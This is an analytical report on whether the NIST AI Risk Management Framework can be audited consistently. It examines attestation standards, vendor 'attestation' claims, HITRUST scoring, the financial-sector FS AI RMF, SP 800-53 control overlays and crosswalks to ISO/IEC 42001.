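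The criteria problem is smaller in this kind of engagement, but the PCAOB still requires suitable criteria. Before the practitioner arrived, the bank and its customer supplied them by choosing the course, date and list of people that made GOVERN 2.2 specific.

Customers who weren't involved in agreeing on the procedures may have trouble using the results. Under the PCAOB's text, the practitioner must restrict the report to the parties who agreed on the procedures and accept responsibility for whether those procedures are sufficient. A software company with thousands of customers can't realistically negotiate with each one.

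Accounting firms already sell agreed-upon procedures engagements for AI. One such firm, Sensiba, offers them under AT-C 215, an AICPA attestation standard, and its marketing page *AI Accuracy* says that clients can define exactly what they want tested. Recalculating a model's accuracy on a sample suits this kind of engagement because the result is a number. Sensiba also lists "reviewing AI governance and oversight structures", which the parties would have to make much more specific.

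The page begins with a customer question, "How do we know your AI can be trusted?" A practitioner can't answer it directly through agreed-upon procedures. The PCAOB doesn't allow the practitioner to write that "nothing came to my attention" that suggests a problem, because readers could take that as reassurance about the whole subject. The practitioner can instead report every finding, however small, unless the parties have agreed on a threshold for leaving some out.

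### What companies have announced

The earliest of the company assessments was of Vertex AI, Google Cloud's platform for building and running AI models. The cybersecurity firm Coalfire carried it out in late 2023 and described it in *Coalfire Partners with Google Cloud to Assess AI Governance and Security Risks* (Pote, Shurbutt and colleagues, 2024). Coalfire broke the AI RMF down into 72 assessment objectives, the same number as the framework's subcategories, and analysed each in terms of testing and validation throughout the system's life. So at least one firm has found it possible to go through the entire framework.

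In their public account of the assessment, Pote and colleagues do not give a result for any of the 72 objectives or explain how they graded them. If each objective corresponds to one subcategory, the five parts of MEASURE 2.6 were combined into a single objective, and a reader can't tell what the result would have been if Google had achieved only four of them. By contrast, Coalfire does explain that its readiness assessments for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, divide gaps into major and minor nonconformities.

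Google Cloud's post gave "Mature" as the headline result of a "third-party AI readiness assessment" and said the work had helped the company improve. This sounds like an advisory assessment, which is sensible to buy but gives a customer less to rely on than an opinion issued under attestation standards. The "Mature" rating also means little without its scale.

In the same Coalfire post, Pote and colleagues give the general advice to use "specific targets, thresholds and metrics" because these reduce ambiguity about what counts as a nonconformity. They say Google monitored Vertex AI's outputs for inaccuracy and unfairness through automated evaluation, human evaluation and red-teaming, but don't publish any thresholds.

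The post also quotes GOVERN 2.1, on clear roles, but mislabels it GOVERN 3.2, which is about human oversight of AI systems. This may be only a slip in a blog post, and it is weak evidence about the quality of the assessment. But anyone who looked up the number in NIST's text would find a different outcome, which is a good reason for assessors to publish the wording and number together.

Two payroll and human resources software companies have since used stronger language. In June 2025, Workday (2025) announced "independent attestation of alignment" with the AI RMF, along with ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Workday said in a separate post that Coalfire had evaluated it against the AI RMF and Schellman had certified it to the ISO standard. In February 2026, Dayforce (2026) announced that it had "attained NIST AI RMF attestation".

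| Subject | AI RMF assessor | Attestation standard named | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud's Vertex AI | Coalfire | None | "Mature", with general lessons |
| Workday's AI governance programme | Coalfire | None | "Alignment" |
| Dayforce | Not named | None | "Attestation" |

The Workday and Dayforce announcements leave out most of what a reader would look for in an attestation report. Neither specifies which subcategories the assessor tested, which AI systems were in scope, what period the work covered, or whether there were any exceptions. Neither gives the company's risk tolerance, which five of the subcategories depend on. The assessors may have recorded these details in full reports that customers can ask for, and they may have followed a recognised attestation standard, but the public statements don't show whether they did either.

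There is some evidence of real scrutiny. Workday's press release quotes Pote as saying that the company explained the design of its AI programme and provided "clear documentation and evidence" for its practices. Dayforce's *Trustworthy AI* (2026) describes an "extremely thorough" auditing partner that pressed for clarity about roles and decisions. Dayforce also says independent auditors check its high-risk models for bias. But Pote's statement is about documentation and practices, and Dayforce's account is mostly about governance, so neither gives much reason to conclude that an assessor measured how well the software performs.

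A company can meet MEASURE 2.11, which covers fairness, even with poor results. Workday says the evaluations validate its commitment to high standards, "including fairness testing", but a customer would still need Workday's test results to find out how much bias there is.

Workday and Dayforce both say they have an AI RMF attestation, and both have ISO/IEC 42001 certification, but an employer choosing between them would have trouble comparing the attestations. One assessor might have tested all 72 subcategories across every product, and the other might have tested only some subcategories for a few products. The employer should probably ask each company for its full report before giving either attestation any weight.

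### Loose uses of the word "attestation"

Companies and assessors do not use the word "attestation" consistently. Workday's press release calls its two results certifications, accreditations and an attestation. WashingtonExec (2025) lists an "AI attestation" among Coalfire's services and describes it as "formal program certification aligned to NIST AI RMF". The list also includes a readiness assessment against the framework. A buyer therefore needs to know which of these services an assessed company purchased.

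Akka, a software company, calls a document about its own practices an "attestation" and says it covers the implementation of "all 14 controls" in the AI RMF. The framework has 72 subcategories in 19 categories, so it isn't obvious what the 14 controls are. An outsider would need a list of them before checking the claim.

HITRUST, which has its own information security framework and assurance programme, has published something much closer to a full method. Its *AI Risk Management Insights* (2024) is a sample report on a fictional company, the Chinstrap Penguin Corporation. The company receives three scores for each subcategory: one for policy, one for procedure and one for implementation. All 216 scores are "Fully Compliant". The report is useful for how HITRUST calculates the scores, since the results themselves are made up.

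HITRUST tests the subcategories indirectly, by mapping its own requirements to them and averaging the results. MANAGE 1.1 is about deciding whether an AI system achieves its purposes and should go ahead. The sample shows two HITRUST requirements under it, one for a general risk management programme and one for criteria on how to treat risks. Neither mentions AI or requires a decision about any particular system. A company with a good security programme could score well on both without having considered whether its chatbot achieves its purpose.

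The averages can also hide a weakness. A subcategory is "Fully Compliant" if its mapped requirements average at least 90%, so one with scores of 100%, 100%, 100% and 70% qualifies at 92.5%, and the main table doesn't show the low score. Something similar seems to happen in the sample. The fictional company falls short on implementing one requirement, about aligning AI projects with the organisation's objectives. HITRUST maps that requirement to four subcategories, and all four still have full marks for implementation. The shortfall does appear in an appendix.

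The scope of the sample covers the company's business management software, two of its sites and a data centre, but doesn't identify any AI system. Even so, the company gets full marks for MEASURE 2.5, under which "the AI system to be deployed" is shown to be valid and reliable.

HITRUST states clearly that the company scored itself, that no outside assessor tested the scores, and that the report is not a certification. A second sample from HITRUST (2024) is based on a validated assessment, so some customers will receive scores that an outside assessor has tested. This is considerably stronger evidence, but the assessor would still be testing HITRUST's requirements, and whether meeting them achieves the NIST outcome depends on the mapping between the two.

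### The accounting profession's position

The AICPA has neither endorsed nor rejected the AI RMF as a basis for opinions. In a March 2025 letter to the White House, the AICPA (2025) wrote that accountants "may look to" the framework when identifying suitable criteria for AI. It added that professional standards require the accountant to evaluate whether a framework provides suitable criteria, and it listed the four attributes such criteria must have. It did not say whether the AI RMF qualifies, so each practitioner has to decide.

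In a joint report, the AICPA and CPA Canada name the lack of suitable criteria as one of the more prominent obstacles to assurance over AI, according to Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*. Users expect AI to be fair and explainable, for example, but without criteria to define those words, any conclusion is open to individual interpretation.

The joint report also points out that many AI systems change after the auditor has tested them, so evidence from one date may not stay relevant. The two bodies suggest that an engagement could cover a period such as six months or a year, with the responsible party choosing the length. This would suit a process like incident handling, since the auditor could look at every incident in the period. The approach is harder to apply to MEASURE 2.5 if the company replaced the model twice during that period,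 because each version might need its own test.

Accountants have an interest in this market, and the joint report presents their prospects enthusiastically. It notes that some services sold as "assurance" come from consultancies and others that may not follow the professional standards accountants do. The warning is fair, but it also promotes accountants' services. The report's admission about criteria is more persuasive because it gives clients a reason to hesitate before buying those services.

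In November 2025, Richard Jackson, who leads work on AI assurance at the accounting firm EY, said in the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* that auditors look to frameworks such as the AI RMF but "will need to supplement or augment them", either by themselves or with software developers. He explained that people need very different levels of precision from an AI system that books a holiday and one that performs heart surgery.

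In the same article, Danielle Supkis Cheek of Caseware, an audit software company, said the vendor first has to consider its risks and what it is trying to guard against, which later helps determine the criteria. She calls this "scope negotiation". She also said her company prefers the term "evaluation report" because "assurance" is regulated in some places.

Supplementing the framework in this way would make many of the subcategories testable, but many versions of the AI RMF would then be in use at once. Coalfire already has its 72 objectives, HITRUST has its mapped requirements, and Sensiba has its own "AI Internal Controls Framework." Auditors from the same firm might agree quite often, but auditors from different firms could be testing different things under the same NIST code.

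### Customer demand and audits of the leading developers

Much of the demand for auditors' verdicts comes from customers. Sensiba advertises its reports as a way to shorten sales negotiations, and Akka says that its federal and financial customers expect AI risk management to follow NIST guidance.

The most ambitious proposal for outside checks concerns the developers of the most capable AI systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* sets out four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence a reader can have in an audit:

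- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. The researchers recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI.
- AAL-2 involves more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's own statements, and a broader look at risks across the company. The researchers want the leading developers to reach it soon.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

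These levels would fill a gap in the AI RMF, because NIST does not specify how much access an assessor needs. Suppose a developer gives an auditor a model to test under MEASURE 2.6. At a low level of assurance, the auditor might accept the developer's word that customers use the same model. At a higher level, the auditor would check. Two reports with a verdict of "met" could therefore rest on very different evidence, and printing the assurance level beside the verdict would alert readers to the difference.

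Greater access doesn't make the criteria more precise, however. An auditor with complete access might still not know whether NIST would call a system safe. To address this, the researchers propose letting auditors define metrics and criteria, instead of only confirming the ones a company has selected. That would stop a company from passing by choosing a generous limit. It would also give auditors more room to differ from one another, so the researchers' proposals to accredit auditors and have a body like the PCAOB oversee them would matter a good deal.

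The researchers also warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading "within days or weeks", and they propose that findings lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold. Auditors would review slow-changing subjects such as governance and safety culture periodically. Major releases and serious incidents would trigger further reviews, and automated monitoring would cover whatever changes fastest.

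If that schedule were applied to the AI RMF, an auditor would test most of the Govern outcomes perhaps once a year and retest MEASURE 2.5 and 2.6 whenever the system changed significantly. An announcement like Workday's or Dayforce's would then need to give an expiry date for each system it covered, as well as the assessment date.

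## What sector profiles and control overlays add

An industry can agree on a single AI RMF supplement, which NIST calls a profile, so that auditing firms don't each create their own. The US financial sector now has a very detailed one. Government security assessors have long used a different method, working from a catalogue of controls that each have their own test procedure.

### The financial sector's framework

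The US Treasury released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework (FS AI RMF) on 19 February 2026. According to *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*, a committee of financial regulators and an industry council developed it together. More than 100 financial institutions took part, from credit unions to multinational banks. The Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit coalition of financial institutions and trade associations, publishes the framework. Its use is voluntary.

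KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026), by people who contributed to the framework, describes its four parts:

- A questionnaire, which a firm uses to place itself at one of four stages of AI adoption.
- A matrix of 230 control objectives, each under a NIST subcategory and matched to a risk.
- A guidebook on using the questionnaire and the matrix.
- A reference guide with five illustrative controls and four examples of evidence for every objective.

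The reference guide contains 1,150 controls and 920 examples of evidence. *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, describes the guide as more than 400 pages long and advises audit professionals to pay close attention to it.

| Function | NIST subcategories | Control objectives | Objectives per subcategory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 19 | 81 | 4.3 |
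| Map | 18 | 47 | 2.6 |
| Measure | 22 | 59 | 2.7 |
| Manage | 13 | 43 | 3.3 |
| Total | 72 | 230 | 3.2 |

Govern gets the most added detail, although an auditor could already test much of it by looking at policies and processes. Measure, which contains all four outcomes about how the AI system itself performs, gets rather less. The averages don't measure the quality of the objectives, and one specific objective under MEASURE 2.6 would be more useful than five vague ones.

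### From GOVERN 1.1 to GV-1.1.1

The matrix lists objective GV-1.1.1 under GOVERN 1.1, which covers legal requirements. A firm meets the objective if it "identifies, monitors, and integrates" the relevant laws, regulations, contracts and sector requirements into its policies, procedures and operations. The objective also covers updating governance documents, aligning daily practice and verifying compliance as the requirements change.

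On 17 April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank relies on a faulty model. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, as *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence* (Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers, 2026) points out. A bank that had been testing its chatbot under the old guidance would have to decide what to do instead.

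An auditor could find out when the bank noticed the change, who decided what it meant for the chatbot, and whether the chatbot's team did anything differently afterwards. Evidence would include a dated entry in the bank's register of rules, the amended policy, and a test report produced under it. If the chatbot policy still relied on the 2011 guidance eight months later, the auditor would have a clear exception.

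GV-1.1.1 is easier to test than GOVERN 1.1 partly because it omits the word "understood". The auditor no longer has to check whether staff understand the rules, only whether the bank acted on them, which is probably what a customer cares about most. But the auditor still has to judge which rules are "applicable" and, because the objective has no deadline, how quickly the bank should respond. One auditor might accept an update after six months, while another might expect it within six weeks.

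A draft HITRUST requirement on the data a company uses for AI shows how much more specific the wording could be. The first five of its eight numbered elements are the sources of constraints to assess: laws, regulatory requirements, contracts, the company's own data rules, and copyrights or commercial interests. The sixth requires the company to act on the assessment. The last two require it to make the assessment before using the data and to repeat it "regularly (at least annually)". An assessor can mark each element separately, and "regularly" has a defined minimum. The sixth element is still open to interpretation, because the company has to act only "if deemed necessary".

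Some of the banks' objectives are testable because they cover much less than the outcome above them. GOVERN 1.2 calls for an organisation to build the characteristics of trustworthy AI, such as safety and fairness, into its policies and practices. One of the objectives under it, GV-1.2.3, is to develop an AI acceptable use policy. Two auditors would rarely disagree about whether a bank has one, but a bank could write an excellent policy on what staff may paste into a chatbot without considering fairness. The other objectives under GOVERN 1.2 may fill that gap, but an audit report should give the result for each objective rather than conclude from a few of them that the bank "meets GOVERN 1.2".

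### Harder cases: privacy, fairness and explanation

The objectives for MEASURE 2.10, on privacy, show how much a profile can add and what its limits are. NIST's outcome is that the organisation examines and documents the privacy risk of its AI system. Illinois Lawyer Now (2026) summarises two of the objectives under it. MS-2.10.1 covers an initial examination of privacy risks, a record of the results, and mechanisms for handling incidents such as data breaches. MS-2.10.3 covers procedures for tracking people's consent and handling requests about their data.

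An auditor can test MS-2.10.3 in several ways. A bank might receive 400 requests in a year from customers who want to see, correct or delete their data. The auditor can take a sample of these requests, check that the bank answered each one in time, and check whether the deleted data is gone from the AI system.

MS-2.10.1 is only slightly easier to test than the NIST subcategory it is based on. One bank might examine the privacy risks of a rented model by reading the supplier's privacy notice, while another might spend two weeks trying to make the model reveal customers' account details. Both would have made an initial examination and documented the results. The auditor has to judge whether the first bank did enough, and the summary of the objective gives no basis for that judgment. Lowenstein Sandler recommends that, before deploying a model, banks run automated tests for whether it has memorised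 client data. If a bank adopted this advice as a control, the auditor would have something more definite to check.

Fairness under MEASURE 2.11 is even harder to test because people disagree about how to measure it. Lowenstein Sandler says the framework covers bias testing, monitoring for drift (changes in a model's behaviour over time) and adverse impact analysis (comparing how often different groups get a favourable decision).

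Suppose a bank's lending model approves 60% of applicants from one group and 51% from another, with 2,000 applicants in each. The second group's approval rate is 85% of the first's. Under a common rule of thumb from US employment law, a ratio below 80% is a warning sign, so one assessor might see no problem. Another might run a statistical test, find the nine-point gap far too large to be chance, and report an exception. A third might want to compare only applicants with similar incomes and debts, which could shrink the gap or widen it.

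All three could defend their approach, and even many bias tests would not show which one to use. To make the outcome testable, the bank has to choose the measure and the limit before it sees the results. Readers could compare two banks only if both made the same choice, or at least published enough data for readers to apply a common measure.

The Cyber Risk Institute submitted its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators. The response argues that firms may be unable to show exactly how an advanced model reached a decision, and proposes that they meet transparency objectives mainly through governance, testing, monitoring and documentation. Firms would compensate for the missing explanation by limiting what the system may do, checking its inputs and outputs, and deploying it gradually.

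This position is realistic, and an auditor can test all of those safeguards. But they are evidence that the bank controls its model, while MEASURE 2.9 is about explaining the model and interpreting its output. A customer who is refused a loan wants to know why, and a good deployment process doesn't provide the reason. If auditors accept the safeguards in place of an explanation, they should state in their reports that they tested the safeguards and not the explanation.

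### The firm chooses its own stage

A firm's stage of AI adoption determines how many objectives apply to it. Accounting firm Schneider Downs' *Navigating the Cyber Risk Institute’s Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* gives the totals:

| Stage | Description | Objectives that apply | Added at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Limited AI features | 21 | 21 |
| Minimal | Low-risk uses | 126 | 105 |
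| Evolving | High-risk uses in production | 193 | 67 |
| Embedded | AI throughout the organisation | 230 | 37 |

Assigning objectives by stage improves on the AI RMF, which lets a company choose its own subcategories. Two banks at the same stage start from the same list, so neither can quietly leave out the objectives it would fail. Staging also suits small firms, since a credit union whose only AI is a spam filter doesn't need 230 objectives.

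The weakness is that each firm determines its own stage. The questionnaire covers six dimensions, including the business impact of AI, the use of suppliers' AI and the sensitivity of data. According to FTI Consulting's *Banking’s AI Rulebook* (2026), a firm starts with the statements for the highest stage and works down, stopping at the first stage where any statement applies. The rule is cautious, since one advanced use is enough to put the whole firm at a higher stage, but FTI Consulting still calls the result "a subjective assessment" on which colleagues in the same firm can disagree.

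FTI Consulting works through a hypothetical mid-sized bank with a customer-facing chatbot and company-wide access to ChatGPT. It considers Minimal a plausible stage for the bank but recommends Evolving as the more conservative choice. KPMG's chart describes AI at the Minimal stage as not external-facing, so the chatbot alone would seem to rule out that stage. The choice determines whether 67 objectives apply, so two honest assessors could be headed for quite different reports on this bank before testing any controls.

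The bank also can't complete the questionnaire properly until it knows where it uses AI. Six objectives under GOVERN 1.6 cover building an inventory of those uses. A bank that doesn't know its loan officers are summarising applications with ChatGPT may place itself at too low a stage, which reduces the number of controls that might have revealed the practice. An auditor should ideally test the inventory first, then the stage, then the objectives. If the auditor accepted the bank's stage without testing it, the report should say so.

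### Whether examiners and auditors use it

Supporters of the FS AI RMF expect it to change how regulators examine banks. PYMNTS's *Regulators Propose Audit-Ready Controls to Govern AI* says examiners "can actually test against" it. Lowenstein Sandler predicts that examiners will use the framework to organise their questions about who owns each control, which system enforces it and what shows that it works. This is only a forecast, and the law firm advises banks on preparing for such examinations.

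As of early December 2026, no examiner or auditor appears to have publicly reported testing a bank against the framework. This is weak evidence that nobody has, because bank examinations are confidential. Reuters' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026) cites people familiar with the examinations, who said in June that regulators were asking banks to map their use of AI in areas such as lending and sanctions screening, and to say whether they had "kill switches". The regulators were trying to understand the technology and were not yet being prescriptive. The article doesn't mention the FS AI RMF.

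Banks should also be careful not to treat the reference guide's examples of evidence as a definitive list. The Cyber Risk Institute told the Financial Stability Board that its framework provides "clear evidentiary expectations", but KPMG calls the examples illustrative and warns that they don't guarantee that a firm will meet regulatory or auditing expectations. Firms have to judge whether each example suits them and whether the evidence is worth the cost of producing it. An auditor has to make the same judgement, so a bank could fail an objective with all four examples of evidence or pass with none of them.

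The framework probably makes assessors more consistent, since they would at least be looking for similar things. But neither the Treasury's announcement nor KPMG's guide reports a trial in which two assessors tested the same bank. Such a trial would be more useful if each assessor also determined the bank's stage independently.

### Controls with a test procedure attached

NIST's own security catalogue goes further than control objectives. Special Publication 800-53 lists security and privacy controls for information systems, and a companion, SP 800-53A, gives a procedure for assessing each one. The procedure divides a control into determination statements, short claims that an assessor can find to be true or not. It then lists documents and records the assessor might examine, people to interview, and mechanisms to test.

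The control AC-2(3) requires an organisation to disable a user account within a set time after the account expires, loses its user, breaks policy or stays inactive for too long. NIST leaves the organisation to decide how quickly it must act and how long an account may stay inactive. SP 800-53A divides the control into six determination statements. Two are that the organisation has defined these time periods, and the other four each cover one reason for disabling an account.

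An assessor can read the policy, interview the administrators, and compare the dates employees left with the dates their accounts stopped working. The assessor marks each statement "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". An organisation that disables expired accounts promptly but overlooks inactive ones gets five findings of "satisfied" and one of "other than satisfied", so a reader can see which requirement it failed.

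NIST could have written the AI RMF's outcomes in this form. Part of MEASURE 2.6 is that an AI system can fail safely. For a bank's chatbot, that part might become the following statements, which are an illustration and not NIST's text:

| Determination statement | How an assessor could check it |
|---|---|
| The bank has listed the failures after which the chatbot must pass a customer to a person | Examine the list and compare it with past incidents |
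| The bank has set a maximum time for passing the customer on | Examine the procedure |
| Staff on the fraud desk know how to take over a conversation | Interview several of them separately |
| The chatbot passes the customer on within that time after each listed failure | Test it by causing each failure |

An auditor could reach a firm conclusion on each of these, and a colleague probably could too. But the bank still chose the list and the time limit, just as organisations fill in the blanks in SP 800-53. Determination statements therefore mainly help assessors agree with one another and do less to help compare organisations.

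SP 800-53A also lets assessors decide how deeply to look and how much to cover. It lists potential methods and objects but doesn't set a sample size. GAO's comparison of the inspectors general showed that detailed metrics alone don't stop assessors from reaching different overall ratings.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, offers something similar for AI. It has a matrix of 243 control objectives and publishes separate audit guidelines for different kinds of company. Its *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers*, for example, has auditors examine procedures, verify that the company keeps a list of applicable regulations, and ensure that it is independently assessed at least once a year.

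The steps are useful, but some are circular. In Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers*, the procedure on legal compliance includes checking alignment with emerging AI regulations and gives the AI RMF as an example. An auditor using the guidelines to learn how to test the AI RMF would be referred back to the AI RMF. The step on reviewing the licences for training datasets is much more helpful because the auditor has a definite set of documents to find.

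### Overlays for AI security

An overlay adapts the SP 800-53 catalogue to a particular technology or community. It can add controls, remove irrelevant ones, explain how to apply the rest, and fill in values the catalogue leaves blank. For example, it can set the same deadline for everyone who uses it, which makes them easier to compare.

NIST's August 2025 concept paper for its Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) series proposed five overlays, covering generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single AI agents, multi-agent systems, and AI developers. For a single agent that reconciles a bank's payments, an overlay might specify which accounts the agent can read, which actions need a person's approval, and how long the bank keeps logs of the agent's activity. An assessor could test those controls with methods that security auditors already know.

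The *SAFEAI Full Report* from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government, also builds on the catalogue. It follows three steps of NIST's older risk management process for information systems: preparing, selecting controls, and assessing them. At the selection step, it identifies controls that AI affects. For example, an access control might already cover a database, but an agency adding an AI model also has to consider who can change the training data or copy the model.

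Both projects could help with MEASURE 2.7, the security subcategory, which a company can meet even if its results are poor. If the company also adopted an overlay, an auditor could test whether particular protections existed and worked.

Overlays would help far less with fairness or culture, because they start from SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* links the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix to 144 of those controls in 19 families. The largest group, with 16 controls, is physical and environmental protection, which includes things like locks and power supplies. Other families cover access, auditing, incident response and personal data, but none covers fairness.

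Safety is a partial exception, because one SP 800-53 control, SI-17, matches part of MEASURE 2.6 rather well. It requires an organisation to list possible failures and carry out a chosen fail-safe procedure when one occurs. But a secure chatbot can give a customer seriously harmful advice while every server is working as intended, and the catalogue has no control for that. The nearest controls to a "safety-first mindset" are about training. An assessor can confirm that all staff took a course, but this doesn't show what they would do under pressure to launch.

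Security also has the advantage that people tend to agree on what a control should achieve, which has little to do with how the control is written. A bank and its assessor usually agree that an intruder shouldn't be able to read the customer database, but they might not agree on how large a gap in loan approvals is acceptable. Even if NIST wrote a determination statement about approval rates, someone would still have to set the acceptable gap.

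### Critical infrastructure and frontier developers

NIST's concept note of 7 April 2026 proposes an AI RMF profile for critical infrastructure. The note is only a plan for the profile, so it doesn't yet give an auditor criteria to test against. A profile could make outcomes such as safe failure easier to test, because operators of power grids and water plants already have engineering limits for quantities such as pressure and voltage. The profile could refer to those limits where the AI RMF refers only to the organisation's risk tolerance.

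The breadth of the subject will make this difficult. The US government counts 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including dams, hospitals, farming and financial services. A rule on how quickly an operator must be able to disconnect an AI system could be vital at a chemical plant but make little sense at a bank. NIST could keep the profile general, but auditors would then face largely the same problem. It could instead add specific values for each sector. The financial framework took more than 100 institutions to write, which suggests that adding these values would be a lot of work.

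Developers of the most capable general-purpose models are a smaller and more uniform group. The profile from the University of California, Berkeley, already takes care of some of the scope with its minimum of eleven subcategories. For two auditors to reach the same conclusion, a profile would also have to settle several matters that banks rarely face:

- What the auditor tests. A developer may have one version of a model with safeguards for the public, another for selected customers, and one without safeguards for its own staff.
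- What result is too dangerous, in terms of a specific test.
- How hard the testers must try, including their expertise, time, tools and access to the model.
- What triggers a new test, such as further training or the addition of new tools.
- Who can approve a release despite a bad result, and where they record the reason.

The Berkeley profile calls for tolerances that prevent unacceptable risks, which is a reasonable aim but a poor criterion for an audit. For the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, a profile could specify a trial in which one group of novices plans laboratory work with the model and another has only the internet. It could then set the largest acceptable difference between the groups' scores. Experts would argue about that number, and about whether a written plan is good evidence of what people can do in a laboratory. But they would argue once, while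 writing the profile, rather than in every audit.

The financial framework's adoption stages would be a poor model to copy here, because a developer that placed itself at too low a stage might escape the tests that would have shown its model to be dangerous. It would be safer to require a basic set of capability tests for every large model and use the results to decide which further controls apply. Someone other than the developers should probably also have a say in the limits. The banks helped write the objectives on which auditors may one day judge them, and because there are only a handful of leading AI developers, each would have far more influence over the text than any one bank had.

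### Box-ticking and ageing

Banks are wary of too much detail. In response to the Financial Stability Board's draft list of sound practices for AI, two trade associations, the Bank Policy Institute and the Institute of International Bankers, warned that turning such practices into "inflexible, AI-specific checklists" would slow adoption and take staff away from more important risks. GFMA (2026), a global association for financial markets, also didn't want examples of good practice to become prescriptive expectations. Neither comment was specifically about the FS AI RMF, but the objection applies to it too.

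The burden is real. A bank at the Evolving stage has 193 objectives to consider. Spending only two days on each would take 386 working days, well over a year of one person's time, and somebody would have to keep the evidence current. Staff under that pressure tend to produce whatever document will close the item. Trade associations have an obvious interest in lighter supervision, but that doesn't make this point wrong.

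Lowenstein Sandler says a bank should be able to produce evidence from its systems, not just from a policy binder. That helps, but collecting logs can also become a formality. A log may show that a bias test ran every night for a year, even though the test used data from customers unlike the ones now applying. An auditor can reduce this problem by re-performing a few controls and checking the results, even when the paperwork is complete. Readers may well learn more from thorough tests of fewer objectives than from one document for each of the 193.

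AIUC, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, suggested a middle course in its own response to the Financial Stability Board, asking for illustrative, non-prescriptive examples of the evidence and decision records that institutions should have. The reference guide already takes roughly that approach. A small bank can produce something simpler, but its auditor then has to decide whether it is good enough.

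Detailed guidance also ages quickly. The FS AI RMF cites the regulators' 2011 guidance on model risk, which they replaced 57 days after the Treasury released the framework. *Control 2.11*, an unofficial fairness control for financial firms, cites the same 2011 guidance on a page with a verification date of April 2026. Test methods can go out of date as well. The Cyber Risk Institute notes that generative systems can produce different outputs under identical conditions, so it favours continuous monitoring and expert spot-checks over tests designed for fixed software.

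However, GV-1.1.1 still applied after the guidance changed. It covers keeping up with requirements "as requirements evolve", and the new guidance gave auditors a better way to test it. Only the list of references became outdated. A profile can therefore keep its objectives stable and leave test methods, limits and references to a separate document that is revised more often. The auditor's report would then have to identify the versions of both the profile and the separate document.

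The numbering could cause more trouble, because a code like GV-1.1.1 is based on NIST's GOVERN 1.1. If NIST's revision of the AI RMF moves or deletes subcategories, the Cyber Risk Institute will have to renumber its objectives or keep codes that no longer match NIST's. Banks that have already entered 193 of those codes into their compliance software will probably prefer to keep them.

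## What crosswalks to other standards add

A crosswalk pairs the elements of one framework with those of another, which can help a company that already follows another standard reuse its evidence for the AI RMF. If a bank keeps test records for a different standard, for example, its auditor can use a crosswalk to get from MEASURE 2.1 to those records. Some assessors go further, as HITRUST does when it scores NIST's subcategories by averaging results on its own requirements. Whether this is justified depends on what each match in the crosswalk means.

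### What a match can mean

Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) set out NIST's method for describing matches between documents in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (IR 8477). They wrote it for cybersecurity and privacy documents but expect it to work for other subjects. In the simplest kind of mapping, called a concept crosswalk, a match means only that two items are related, whether they are equivalent or one is a small part of the other. These crosswalks "save people a little time", but users still have to read both documents to find out how the items are related.

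A more informative kind of mapping borrows from set theory and treats each requirement as a set of things to do. Let requirement A be {test, record}, meaning that a company must test its AI system and record the results. A can relate to another requirement, B, in five ways:

| Relationship of A to B | Example of B | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | {test, record} | A and B contain the same duties |
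| Subset of | {test, record, publish} | B contains everything in A and more |
| Superset of | {test} | A contains everything in B and more |
| Intersects with | {record, publish} | They overlap, but each has something the other lacks |
| No relationship | {train staff} | They have nothing in common |

If A equals B or is a subset of it, a company that has done everything in B has also done everything in A. If A only intersects with B, the auditor knows that some of the evidence for B will be useful for A, but not how much or which part of A it covers.

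Partial overlaps can also disappear across a chain of crosswalks. Suppose requirement A is to test and record, B is to record and publish, and C is to publish and train staff. A and B share recording, and B and C share publishing, but A and C share nothing. A company that maps an AI RMF outcome to a second standard, and from there to a third, could therefore end up with evidence that has no bearing on the original outcome, even if both matches are genuine.

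If A and C each include more than half of B's duties, they must have some in common. For example, if B has ten duties and A and C each include six of them, A and C share at least two. But "intersects with" doesn't specify the size of the overlap.

The relationship also depends on whether the mapper compares the wording of two items, their meaning, or the results of carrying them out. Scarfone and colleagues give the example of two nearly identical NIST outcomes on managing credentials, one for "users" and the other for "individuals". The outcomes only intersect when compared word for word, but they are equal in meaning if both documents use the two terms for the same people.

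### From MEASURE 2.6 to an ISO certificate

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to manage its AI. Organisations can be certified as conforming to it, and accreditation bodies check the certifiers. *A blueprint has to choose* (Saxton, 2026) reports that UKAS, the UK's accreditation body, granted its first accreditation for this standard to the certifier BSI in January. The AI RMF has no comparable scheme.

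NIST has published a crosswalk that pairs every one of the 72 subcategories with at least one part of ISO/IEC 42001. It is a concept crosswalk, which means it shows that two items are related but not how. NIST based it on the final draft of the ISO standard, so an auditor should check the references against the published text. A few labels are inconsistent. For example, under GOVERN 3.2, on human oversight, NIST lists "B.3.2 Management review inputs", but elsewhere in the table B.3.2 covers AI roles and responsibilities, and management review inputs are in 9.3.2.

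NIST's crosswalk matches MEASURE 2.6, on safety, with the ISO standard's clause 8.2 on risk assessment and three items from its guidance on controls: B.6.2.4 on verification and validation, B.6.2.6 on operation and monitoring, and B.6.2.8 on event logs. A company may leave out an ISO control if it justifies the omission, so a certificate doesn't guarantee that all three controls are in place.

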